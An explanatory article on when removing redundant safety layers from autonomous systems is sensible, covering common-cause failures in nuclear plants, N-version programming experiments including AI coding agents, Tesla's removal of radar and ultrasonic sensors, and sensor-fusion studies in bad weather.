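# Removing redundant safety layers from autonomous systems to save cost

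## What does a redundant safety layer do?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task, such as driving a car or writing and running software, without a person controlling each step. Engineers add safety layers because these systems sometimes fail. A safety layer is any component, person or procedure meant to prevent harm when another part of the system fails, such as a second kind of sensor, an employee with a stop button, or a rule that somebody must approve an action before the software takes it. Layers cost money and get in the way, so companies sometimes remove them. Tesla, the US electric-car maker, began dropping radar from its cars in 2021 and has relied on cameras since. Whether removing a layer is reckless or sensible depends largely on how much harm it was preventing. The calculation is simple, but people usually have a poor idea of one of the numbers in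 it.

### Redundancy and shared causes

A system has redundancy when more than one layer can catch the same failure. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016), a post for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains the terms using pumps. A plant with several pumps instead of one has redundancy. Separate pipes and compartments make the pumps independent, so one burst pipe does not stop them all. Running some pumps on electric motors and others on steam adds diversity, so a power cut stops only the electric ones. Diverse redundancy is redundancy between layers that work on different principles, such as electric and steam pumps, or a camera and a radar on the same car.

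Diversity is meant to protect against common-cause failure, in which one condition disables several layers at once. *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, a post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, gives the example of someone who sets several clock radios, some to a buzzer and some to different stations, to avoid oversleeping. The extra radios help if one breaks, but a power cut silences them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists design errors, manufacturing defects, maintenance mistakes and natural events among the possible common causes in its safety glossary. It adds that a fault in a backup may stay hidden until a test or until the main system fails.

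Nuclear regulators have recorded common-cause failures for decades. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar et al., 2026) describes a database in which nine countries pool their plants' records. It holds 2,197 events in which one cause impaired two or more similar components, such as pumps, diesel generators or valves. A given group of components suffers such an event about once in a hundred years. In 173 of the events, every redundant component failed. The main causes of these total failures were human actions in designing or operating the equipment, rather than bad manufacturing, so better-made components would not have prevented most of them. Digital control equipment accounts for only ten of the events, but five of those were total failures. Ten events are too few to support a firm conclusion, but one would expect a high share of total failures,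 since identical copies of a program contain identical bugs.

### Sensors and people as layers

Automated cars use up to four kinds of sensor. Cameras capture fine detail, including colours and road signs, but software has to work out distances from geometry. Lidar sends out laser light and times the reflections to produce an accurate three-dimensional map. Radar uses reflected radio waves to measure an object's distance, direction and speed, but gives a coarser picture. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as largely immune to poor lighting and highly resilient in bad weather, and cameras as sensitive to both. Ultrasonic sensors use echoes of sound. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that they are cheap and sturdy but have a short range, and suit jobs like parking.

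An oversight layer is a safety layer, either a person or another program, that watches or approves what an automated system does. In a car with driver assistance, the software may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that duty, although companies testing robotaxis often have an employee, called a safety monitor, ride along for a while to intervene. The same software can therefore be acceptable with an attentive driver but dangerous with nobody watching, because an error the driver would have corrected may cause a crash.

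### What a second layer is worth

Take a first layer, A, with a second layer, B, behind it. B prevents harm only when a hazard turns up, A misses it, and B then catches it. So:

harm prevented by B = rate of hazards × P(A misses) × P(B catches, given that A missed)

Here P stands for probability. Suppose that a car meets one hazard per 1,000 miles, that A misses one hazard in 10,000, and that every hazard both layers miss causes harm. A then misses 100 hazards per billion miles. The table shows one case in which B catches 90% of the hazards A misses, and another in which B catches only 30% because the same fog often keeps both layers from detecting hazards.

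| Per billion miles | B catches 90% of A's misses | B catches 30% of A's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Missed by A | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by B | 90 | 30 |
| Harm with both layers | 10 | 70 |
| Harm after removing B | 100 | 100 |
| Increase from removal | tenfold | about 1.4 times |

The last factor in the formula is B's success rate on the hazards that A missed. Those hazards are not a representative sample, so this rate can differ from B's success rate on all hazards. Suppose that 1% of hazards occur in fog, but 80 of A's 100 misses happen there. Suppose also that B catches 90% of hazards in clear weather and 15% in fog, whether or not A catches them. B then catches 18 of A's 20 misses in clear weather and 12 of A's 80 misses in fog, for a total of 30 out of 100. Testing B alone on all hazards would show an 89% success rate, which would suggest that removing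 B multiplies harm by about 9. Removing it would actually multiply harm by about 1.4. The opposite error is also possible, because a mediocre sensor that works well where the main one fails is worth more than its overall success rate suggests.

Removing layer B multiplies harm by a factor that depends only on how much B catches of what A misses. The number of harmful events also depends on A. If A improves until it misses one hazard in 100,000, removing a B that catches 90% of those misses still raises harm tenfold, but from one event per billion miles to ten. Before A improved, the increase would have been from 10 to 100. A firm that says its main system is now good enough to run without a backup is arguing about the number of events, and the argument can be correct even when the factor is alarming.

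Fog can degrade different kinds of sensor at the same time. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) describes an outdoor site where Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office used all three kinds of sensor to observe fixed targets up to 250 metres away between January 2022 and March 2024. All three performed worse in the rain and fog episodes analysed. Much of the degradation came from water on the equipment. In light rain, droplets on a camera's window at times blurred the image more than an earlier downpour had. During one foggy morning the radar signal kept weakening, which the researchers attribute to moisture building up on the sensor and the targets.

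This is slightly at odds with the usual account. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, for instance, reports that lidar loses about a quarter of its range in fog while radar keeps working. Both can be right, since radio waves may pass through fog well enough and still be weakened by a wet surface at either end of their path. The British team measured signal strength and image sharpness, not whether a car would have missed a pedestrian, and their paper covers only a few days in detail. The results therefore establish that camera, lidar and radar share a cause of degradation, but not how often a car would lose all three at once.

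### Why independence needs evidence

The chance that both layers fail is the product of their separate chances of failure only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, the calculation needs the conditional probability that one layer fails when the other has failed. If failures were independent, two ordinary layers would make a very reliable system. Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs this way through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

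*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished, and then all 27 ran on one million random cases. Individually, 23 versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. That is about ten times the 126 or so joint failures expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates.

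The students made the same mistakes because they found the same things hard. They had not copied from one another, and shared teaching does not explain the result, since the common faults turned up at both universities. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. How much a backup catches therefore depends on which system it backs up. In the terms used above, with the first version as A and the second as B, B catches 194 of A's 231 misses on this fault, or 84%. If the first version is the backup instead, it catches none of the second's 37 misses.

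Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, and they wrote that N-version systems might still work, but less well than the theory of independence predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complaining of inaccurate statements about their work. A follow-up analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce the faults that versions share.

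The result still held forty years later, when AI coding agents wrote the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents that write and debug programs on their own. Forty-eight versions, written by five agent systems in three programming languages, passed the entry test. They failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometrical error, drawing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

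Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three versions vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting corrects an error that only one version makes, but it doesn't help when two of the three make the same error.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the benefit of redundancy is lost when failures are not independent. It used programs that twelve language models had written for 224 contest-style problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the gain expected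 from independent failures. The study tested programs, not monitors, but it is a reason to be wary of using an AI model to check the work of a near copy of itself.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Joint failures at those rates are too rare to appear in a test of practical length. At more ordinary failure rates, testers can check for independence by collecting the cases that A missed and seeing what B did with them.

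### What a layer costs

The obvious cost of a redundant layer is money. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) ranks cameras as cheap, radar as middling and lidar as expensive. For software, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, although AI has made each version far cheaper to produce. Knight and Leveson doubted that many projects could afford to duplicate everything, and expected designers to protect only the functions that could do the most damage.

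A second layer also raises false alarms, which can themselves cause harm in a moving car. Radar is prone to false detections on metal objects, according to *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025), and rain can add more, according to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*. The worked example can be extended to false alarms with invented numbers. If B brakes needlessly once every 100,000 miles, it makes 10,000 needless stops per billion miles. If one in 100 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, B causes 100 collisions while preventing 90 harmful events, or only 30 if fog has cut its catch rate to 30%. Unless the events B prevents are much more serious than the collisions it causes, the car is safer without it.

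When three layers disagree, the majority can decide, but a system with two needs a rule for disagreements, and a good rule exists only if the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system, because the crew could fly and land safely by other means. A car at motorway speed has no such simple fallback. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, either braking or carrying on could be wrong. Redundancy also adds parts that can fail, so a redundant system can be less reliable than the simpler one it replaced.

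Finally, people may take less care when they know there is a backup. A driver who trusts the automatic brakes may look at a phone. Designers can also become less careful. Some advocates of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting among the versions would compensate, and Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the software by mail order. In the worked example, a B that catches 90% of A's misses cuts harm by a factor of ten. If the people responsible for A relax until it misses ten times as many hazards, they cancel that benefit while the owner continues to pay for B.

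A layer can therefore be worth removing if it catches little of what the other layers miss or does more damage than it prevents. Deciding is difficult because a layer's drawbacks show up long before its benefits. With the numbers above, a fleet that drives a million miles would record about ten needless stops from layer B and would have a more than 90% chance of recording no catches.

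## What did Tesla remove from its cars, and why?

Tesla dropped the forward-facing radar from its cars in 2021 and 2022, and began dropping the ultrasonic parking sensors in late 2022. Both times it sold cars without the sensor before its camera software could do everything the sensor had helped with. Its reasons are disputed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the cameras had become so good that radar was making the cars worse. The Washington Post, relying largely on former employees, reported in March 2023 that he wanted to save money.

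### The removals

In late May 2021 Tesla announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar. NECN reported that the change applied to cars built from 27 April, about four weeks before the announcement. These cars relied on eight cameras and a neural network, which Tesla calls Tesla Vision, for emergency braking and Autopilot, its driver-assistance package.

These were Tesla's two most popular models. According to *Tesla All-In For Computer Vision* (2021), an article from DeepLearning.AI, Tesla wanted to gather data and refine the system before changing its other models and the cars it sold abroad. More cars produce more data, but a company worried mainly about the risk would have started with its least popular models. Tesla removed radar from the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, according to Motor Authority.

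Tesla also stopped using radar in cars that already had it. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* (2021) reports that version 9 of the test software for "Full Self-Driving", the driver-assistance system now called FSD (Supervised), ignored the radar and used only the cameras. Tesla released that version in July 2021. The Post reported that Tesla disabled radar more widely in customers' cars soon after the May announcement. Later, The Drive found that Tesla's technicians were unplugging the radar in some older cars during routine service visits. The estimate listed the work at no charge, so an owner who didn't read it closely could approve the work without noticing.

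On 4 October 2022 Tesla announced that it would also drop the twelve ultrasonic sensors in each car's bumpers, again starting with the Model 3 and Model Y. Brad Templeton, who writes about automated driving, explains in *Tesla removes ultrasonic sensors and disables parking features* (Brad Ideas, 2022) that the sensors helped with parking and gave the software a separate check on how close the car was to a guardrail. They also covered the ground right in front of the bumper, which the cameras can't see. Without the sensors, the software has to remember what the cameras last saw there.

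### Missing functions and ratings

The first cars without radar could do less than the cars they replaced. Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, worked only up to 75 mph and left a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. Tesla warned that Smart Summon, which drives the car to its owner, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance might be off at delivery. It promised to start restoring functions within weeks.

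The speed limit for cars without radar rose slowly. Electrek (2022) reported that it stayed at 75 mph until May 2022, although Motor Authority reported a limit of 80 mph for the Model S and Model X that February. Templeton reported that it was 85 mph by October 2022, compared with 90 mph for cars using radar. In 2023 InsideEVs still listed the 85 mph limit and the longer following distance among the drawbacks of Tesla Vision.

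The new cars lost safety ratings that were later restored. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, removed the check marks its car-buyer website had shown for four recommended safety technologies: forward collision warning, lane departure warning, and two kinds of automatic braking support. Krisher (2021), in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*, reports that Consumer Reports then withdrew its "Top Pick" status from the affected cars, and that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars, said it would withdraw its highest award. Jake Fisher, who runs car testing at Consumer Reports, said carmakers very rarely remove safety features in the middle of a production run, even temporarily (quoted in Claims Journal, 2021).

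None of this meant that the cars had failed a test. Tesla maintained that collision warning and emergency braking still worked and only needed new ratings, as Teslarati's *Tesla Vision* (2021) reported. Consistent with this, NHTSA told reporters that Tesla had briefed it on the change and that check marks covered only the production range it had tested, according to Electrek. But Tesla changed the sensors and sold the cars before independent testers examined the new system.

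IIHS then tested the Model 3 without radar. On 29 June 2021, IIHS and Consumer Reports restored their endorsements, but some of NHTSA's check marks were still missing. The Model Y got its IIHS award in December. IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3* lists the camera-only car as "Superior" in the daytime pedestrian test and the earlier version with radar as "Advanced". TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* (2022) reports that Tesla has cited such results as evidence that its cars stayed as safe or became safer.

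These ratings are good evidence that emergency braking worked without radar in the situations IIHS tested, but weaker evidence that radar was contributing nothing. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the "Superior" ratings came after a software update, so better software may explain the improvement. A daylight pedestrian test also provides little evidence about performance in rain or low sun, when a second kind of sensor would be most useful.

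Cars without the ultrasonic sensors at first lacked Park Assist, which warns of nearby objects at low speed, as well as automatic parking and both versions of Summon. Park Assist began to return about five months later, in March 2023, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Vision Park Assist Launches for Cars without Ultrasonic Sensors* (2023). Templeton wondered why Tesla hadn't waited for the replacement software. He noted that Tesla was selling every car it could make, so it probably didn't fear losing sales.

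### Tesla's explanation

Musk gave his main reason on Twitter on 10 April 2021, before the announcement: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He wrote that vision was much more precise, so Tesla should concentrate on it instead of on sensor fusion, which combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. When only two layers disagree, there is no majority to settle it. Musk's solution was to always believe the cameras, which would make the radar useless as a backup.

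Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, expanded on this at a computer-vision conference in June. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop* quotes him as saying that vision was roughly 100 times better than radar. He argued that with a gap that large, radar mostly adds noise. *Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on the talk, records some of his examples. Manhole covers could return a stronger signal than the car ahead and trigger emergency braking, and bridges could make the car slow down for no reason. When the vehicle in front braked very hard, the radar could lose track of it and then pick it up again. Karpathy also showed the new system starting to slow for a stationary vehicle at 180 metres, whereas the old camera-and-radar system had detected it only at 110.

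Tesla also argued that cameras should be enough because people drive with their eyes. According to Gizmodo, Musk tweeted in February 2022 that the road system was designed for eyes and brains. That is a reason to think a camera-only car is possible, but it doesn't show that the one Tesla was selling in 2021 was good enough.

Musk thought that a good enough radar would improve on cameras alone. In private messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but added that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar would make the car less safe than cameras alone. Carscoops dates the remark to 2021, so it was not a later change of mind. Lambert published the messages in 2025, and in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) he treats them as an admission that radar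 plus vision is safer. That overstates Musk's claim, which applied only to a kind of radar he said did not exist. Lambert is more persuasive when he notes that he replied with examples of high-definition radars already available, and that Musk did not respond to them.

Tesla later fitted a new radar to some cars. InsideEVs reported that a 2023 teardown confirmed a unit called "Phoenix" in a Model X with the company's Hardware 4 computer. Carscoops took the return of radar as an apparent acknowledgement that the cars needed it, but it is equally consistent with Musk's 2021 comments about better radar. The presence of the radar also does not mean that the driving software uses it. In July 2026 NHTSA was still describing the system under investigation as "vision-only".

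### What Tesla tested first

Tesla tested extensively before it dropped radar, and TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) gives the fullest account. Engineers collected a million ten-second videos from customers' cars and labelled the distance and speed of six billion objects in them. Radar helped produce those labels, since a computer processing the recordings afterwards has time to check the camera's estimates against the radar.

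The engineers then ran the new network in "shadow mode", in which it made predictions inside customers' cars without controlling them. Tesla compared its output with the old network's output, the radar data and the driver's actions. More than 200 triggers flagged moments to examine, such as when the camera and radar disagreed or a car entered a tunnel. The team corrected the errors and added similar examples to the training data, going through this process seven times. By the end, the new system had higher precision (the share of its detections that were real) and recall (the share of real objects it detected) than the old one with radar, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*.

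This was a serious effort, but it compared a new vision network without radar to an old vision network with radar. A much better new network could outperform the old one even if adding radar would have improved it further. To measure radar's value, Tesla needed to compare the new network with and without radar and, above all, count the hazards that the new network missed and radar caught. Shadow mode was well suited to collecting those cases because the cars still had both sensors, but new cars could no longer supply them once Tesla stopped fitting radar.

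The driving record was also short. According to the viewer's notes, Karpathy said the old system crashed once per 5 million miles and had no crash rate yet for the new one, which had covered 15 million miles, 1.7 million of them on Autopilot. If the old rate refers to Autopilot driving, the old system would average about a third of a crash in 1.7 million miles. A system that crashed twice as often would still have had an even chance of driving that far without a crash. Some of those miles may also have come after the first sales, since Tesla had been shipping the cars for three weeks when Karpathy spoke.

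Less is known about the testing behind Tesla's decision to remove ultrasonic sensors. Before releasing the replacement software, Tesla compared the cameras' distance estimates with ultrasonic readings in owners' cars, according to Not Tesla App's *Owner Finds Tesla Is Already Using Vision to Replace Ultrasonic Sensors*. This was the right kind of check, but Tesla had begun selling cars without the sensors before the software was ready.

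### The reported cost motive

The Post's account starts with the parts shortages of 2021. According to Just Auto's summary, radar was expensive, the supply chain was breaking down, and Musk became determined to bring the cost down. Some engineers were "aghast", according to former employees who spoke anonymously for fear of retribution. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* (2023) reports their concern that raindrops or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras and lead to crashes. They asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of removing radar, but Musk overruled them.

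Many outlets repeated this story, but all relied on the Post, so the repetition does not confirm it. The objections are plausible and specific. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the records behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which may show what the company's engineers thought. The former employees also blamed the change for more crashes and needless braking, but complaints and crash data are better evidence of that than their memories.

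Cost was one reason Tesla removed sensors, according to Andrej Karpathy, who left the company in 2022. Templeton's *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* (2022) summarises an interview he gave after leaving. Karpathy said that extra sensors cost money and complicate the software, the supply chain and the factory. Engineers must calibrate them and adapt the code whenever a part changes. He also cited Musk's principle that "the best part is no part". He thought that if cameras were sufficient, the drawbacks of adding other sensors outweighed the benefits.

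The only detailed cost estimate is for the ultrasonic sensors. Teslarati's *Tesla saves an estimated $114 per car by removing USS* (2022) reports that Munro & Associates, a firm that analyses how cars are made, put the saving at $114 per car. Munro expected a total saving of more than $110 million, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Ditching Sensors Could Save Over $110 Million, Says Munro* (2022). At sales of 90,000 cars a month, the figure Templeton used, the saving would be about $123 million a year. The two totals are similar because both depend on Munro's $114 per car, which is an outsider's estimate, not Tesla's own figure.

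The figure for radar is much less reliable. Not a Tesla App put it at more than $500 per car without giving a source. At 90,000 cars a month, that would be more than $540 million a year. Even $100 per car would come to $108 million a year, so Tesla had a substantial financial reason to drop radar if it believed cameras alone were enough.

A parts shortage could have made the saving more urgent. When Tesla dropped radar, there was speculation that it had cars ready to ship except for that part. Templeton mentioned this speculation without endorsing it. He doubted that a shortage explained the removal of the ultrasonic sensors, since they were cheaper and did not seem hard to find.

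Tesla saved nothing on parts by switching off radar in cars it had already sold. This favours Musk's explanation that the sensors were noisy, although supporting a single version of the software is also cheaper. Noisy sensors explain less well why Tesla sold cars without parking warnings for five months, because it could have kept the ultrasonic sensors until the replacement was ready. Cost probably influenced both decisions, but the public evidence does not establish that it was the main reason for either.

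## Are cameras alone enough for automated driving?

Whether cameras alone are enough depends on the task. They are enough to pass the US government's tests of emergency braking and lane keeping, as a Tesla Model Y did in May 2026. There is much less evidence that they are enough for a car to drive itself at normal speeds in fog or low sun with nobody supervising. In research experiments, adding lidar or radar usually improves detection, often by a lot, although the camera software in those experiments is probably much weaker than Tesla's. A second sensor can sometimes make a car worse, as Musk argues, but engineers have ways to prevent this.

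### The case for cameras alone

Every automated car needs cameras, because radar and lidar can't tell a red light from a green one. The dispute is over whether it needs anything else. As Elon Musk argued, people drive by sight, so cameras should be enough in principle. He also called cameras and neural networks the "only way to achieve generalized solution to self-driving", in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. That stronger claim doesn't follow. Human drivers show that a good enough brain can manage with eyes, but a car with less capable software might still benefit from other sensors.

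A car that relies on cameras can compensate for poor visibility in fog by slowing down, as a careful driver would. If its cameras can detect obstacles 50 metres ahead on a wet road, and it reacts in half a second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from about 40 mph. Radar would then mainly let the car drive faster in fog. But slowing down works only if the software correctly estimates how far the cameras can see. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of scrutiny from NHTSA* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software fails to detect when glare or airborne material has degraded the cameras' view.

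The radar that Tesla removed also had weaknesses. Older car radars are poor at telling directions apart. If a radar can separate only objects that are at least 4 degrees apart, then at 100 metres it may merge two objects up to 7 metres apart, or about two lanes. Many older radars don't measure height either, so a bridge over the road can look much like a lorry stopped beneath it. Carmakers often responded by making the software give less weight to stationary objects. This reduced needless braking, but it made radar least useful for detecting stopped vehicles, which are among the most dangerous hazards.

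Using one kind of sensor also makes the software simpler. Every car in the fleet supplies the same kind of training data, and engineers don't have to line up images with radar returns. Extra sensors add computing time. In one experiment described below, a system processed 20.5 frames a second using lidar and radar, but only 13.5 when it also used a camera. Methods for using radar may be less mature, too. *SpaRC-AD* (2025) calls radar fusion "overlooked yet promising" in research on end-to-end driving, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into a planned path.

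### What radar and lidar add

Radar and lidar measure distance directly, whereas camera software has to infer it. If the software uses a car's width to work out its distance and overestimates that width by 5%, it will place the car 5% too far away, which is an error of 5 metres at 100 metres. Lidar times a pulse of light to the object and back, so a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres at any distance. Radar also measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected waves.

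Lidar and radar supply their own illumination, so darkness has little effect on them. Fog affects lidar more. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), bad weather lowers the contrast of camera images and scatters lidar's light, which leaves fewer and less stable points. Radar is less affected, but *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) describes it as poor at detecting small or distant objects. Radar could therefore be good at detecting cars in fog but still miss a child.

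Low sun can wash out a camera image but has little effect on radar. Lidar has a different glare problem, because strong reflections can produce false points. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) presents software to remove this glare and says that older lidars used spinning designs partly to avoid it. The software had not yet been tested in outdoor traffic, where sunlight adds more interference.

Cameras, lidar and radar therefore tend to fail in different conditions, although water can degrade all three at once, as the British weather tests showed.

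### When two sensors disagree

In August 2025, Uber's chief executive asked why Tesla didn't add lidar, and Musk repeated his objection to mixing sensors. "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," he wrote, according to Teslarati, and he asked which sensor should prevail when their readings conflict. He also claimed, falsely, that this was why Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, couldn't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel, and by February 2026 Waymo's description of its fully autonomous driving included freeways.

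When a camera and a radar disagree about a distance, the standard way to combine their measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. Suppose the camera's estimates are typically off by 2 metres and the radar's by 0.5 metres, and the errors are independent. The camera gets a weight of 1/2² = 0.25 and the radar 1/0.5² = 4, so the radar has 4/4.25, or 94%, of the total weight. The combined estimate has a typical error of √(1/4.25), or about 0.49 metres, which is slightly better than the radar alone and about four times better than the camera alone. Adding even a very poor sensor can't increase the typical error, as long as the software has the right figure for that sensor's error.

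Combining the readings can give a bad distance estimate when that figure is wrong. Suppose the car ahead is 80 metres away and the camera's estimate is correct, but the radar has picked up a bridge at 40 metres. If the software treats the bridge as a normal radar measurement of the car, it will place the car about 42 metres away and may brake hard. A second sensor can do the kind of harm that Musk describes. But the two readings differ by 40 metres, when sensors this accurate would typically differ by about 2, so software can easily detect that they don't come from the same object.

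It then has to decide whether there is an obstacle at 40 metres. Two simple rules are to brake when either sensor detects something, or to brake only when both do. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear roads, independently of the other. The last two columns also assume that one check in 1,000 involves a real obstacle.

| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms on clear road | Misses per million checks | False alarms per million checks |
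|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% | 10 | 9,990 |
| Either sensor detects | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.1 | 19,880 |
| Both sensors detect | 1.99% | 0.01% | 20 | 100 |

Compared with one sensor, the "either" rule prevents about ten misses but causes nearly 10,000 extra false alarms. The "both" rule nearly eliminates false alarms but doubles the misses. Under that rule, the second sensor provides no backup, and removing it would halve the misses. Real systems combine many readings before braking, so their error rates should be far lower, but designers still have to trade misses against false alarms.

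A better rule accounts for conditions. Suppose the software starts with a 1% chance that there is an obstacle ahead. If the radar detects one and an equally reliable camera does not, their evidence cancels out and the chance remains 1%. Now suppose fog makes the camera miss half of all obstacles, while its false-alarm rate and the radar's performance stay the same. The camera's failure to detect anything is now only weak evidence that the road is clear, so the chance of an obstacle rises to about one in three, which is high enough to justify slowing down.

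Which sensor the software should rely on depends on how well each is working at that moment. Always relying on the camera works well in clear weather but badly in fog. The difficulty is getting the software to detect when a sensor has become unreliable, which several recent experiments address.

### Experiments in bad weather

Most of these experiments measure average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a system finds more of the real objects and falls when it makes more false detections. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) tested a published network on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. To imitate fog on the lens, they blurred parts of the camera images, using patterns from images taken through dirty lenses. The camera-only score fell from 35.6 to 20.9, while the score for cameras and lidar together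 fell only from 68.5 to 65.7. When they instead deleted lidar points at random and left the camera images clean, the combined score fell to 50.1.

Lidar compensated very well for a dirty camera, and cameras did less well when the lidar was damaged. But the researchers degraded only one sensor at a time, and real fog would affect both. The small drop from 68.5 to 65.7 is therefore better evidence about a dirty lens than about driving in fog.

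*K-Radar*, a collection of recorded drives in rain, fog, sleet and snow, allows a more realistic test. It includes cameras, lidar and "4D" radar, a newer type that measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) describes a single network that can use any combination of the three. The researchers trained it on all the combinations and then compared them. These are its scores for detecting ordinary cars:

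| Sensors | All conditions | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.8 | no score |
| Radar | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Camera and lidar | 76.4 | 57.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 65.4 |
| All three | 79.3 | 65.8 |

The camera's 14.8 reveals very little about Tesla. It scored only 14.9 even in normal weather, and the researchers acknowledge that their camera software was a limitation. The results for lidar and radar are more informative. Lidar was far better overall, but radar was slightly better in heavy snow, and the two together beat either one by about nine points. That is the benefit one would hope for from sensors with different weaknesses. (Radar's higher score in snow than overall doesn't mean that snow helps it. The snowy recordings may simply contain easier scenes.)

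Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used the same collection of drives to test something close to Musk's claim, except that the camera was the unreliable sensor. They added a camera to two existing systems that used lidar and radar, and retrained each system with all three sensors. On recordings where snow, rain or fog completely obscured the camera's view, adding the camera lowered one system's detection score from 59.0 to 55.6 and the other's from 38.8 to 25.4, even though both systems still had lidar and radar data.

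The software then learned to estimate how reliable each part of an image was and to give less weight to the unreliable parts. It did this during training by comparing camera features with lidar and radar features from the same place. The images only had to be labelled as clean, partly obscured or fully obscured. The scores on fully obscured images were then 59.0 and 38.4, so nearly all the harm disappeared. Across all conditions, the improved systems scored 82.0 and 71.0, compared with 77.5 and 64.5 without a camera.

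The network did not learn this from ordinary training. When Park and colleagues trained it to set weights for the image without separate training on reliability, it did worse than with no weights at all. So Musk's "sensor contention" is a real problem, and adding a sensor and retraining doesn't reliably solve it. Removing the sensor is one solution, but another worked better in this experiment.

A fault may also affect only part of a sensor's view, as when a raindrop spoils one patch of a camera image. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* that common fusion methods let errors from the bad patch spread, while methods that switch off the whole camera discard good information. Their software estimates reliability patch by patch. It drove better than the systems they compared it with when they degraded the camera, the lidar or both. They tested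 driving rather than just detection, but in a simulator with artificial faults.

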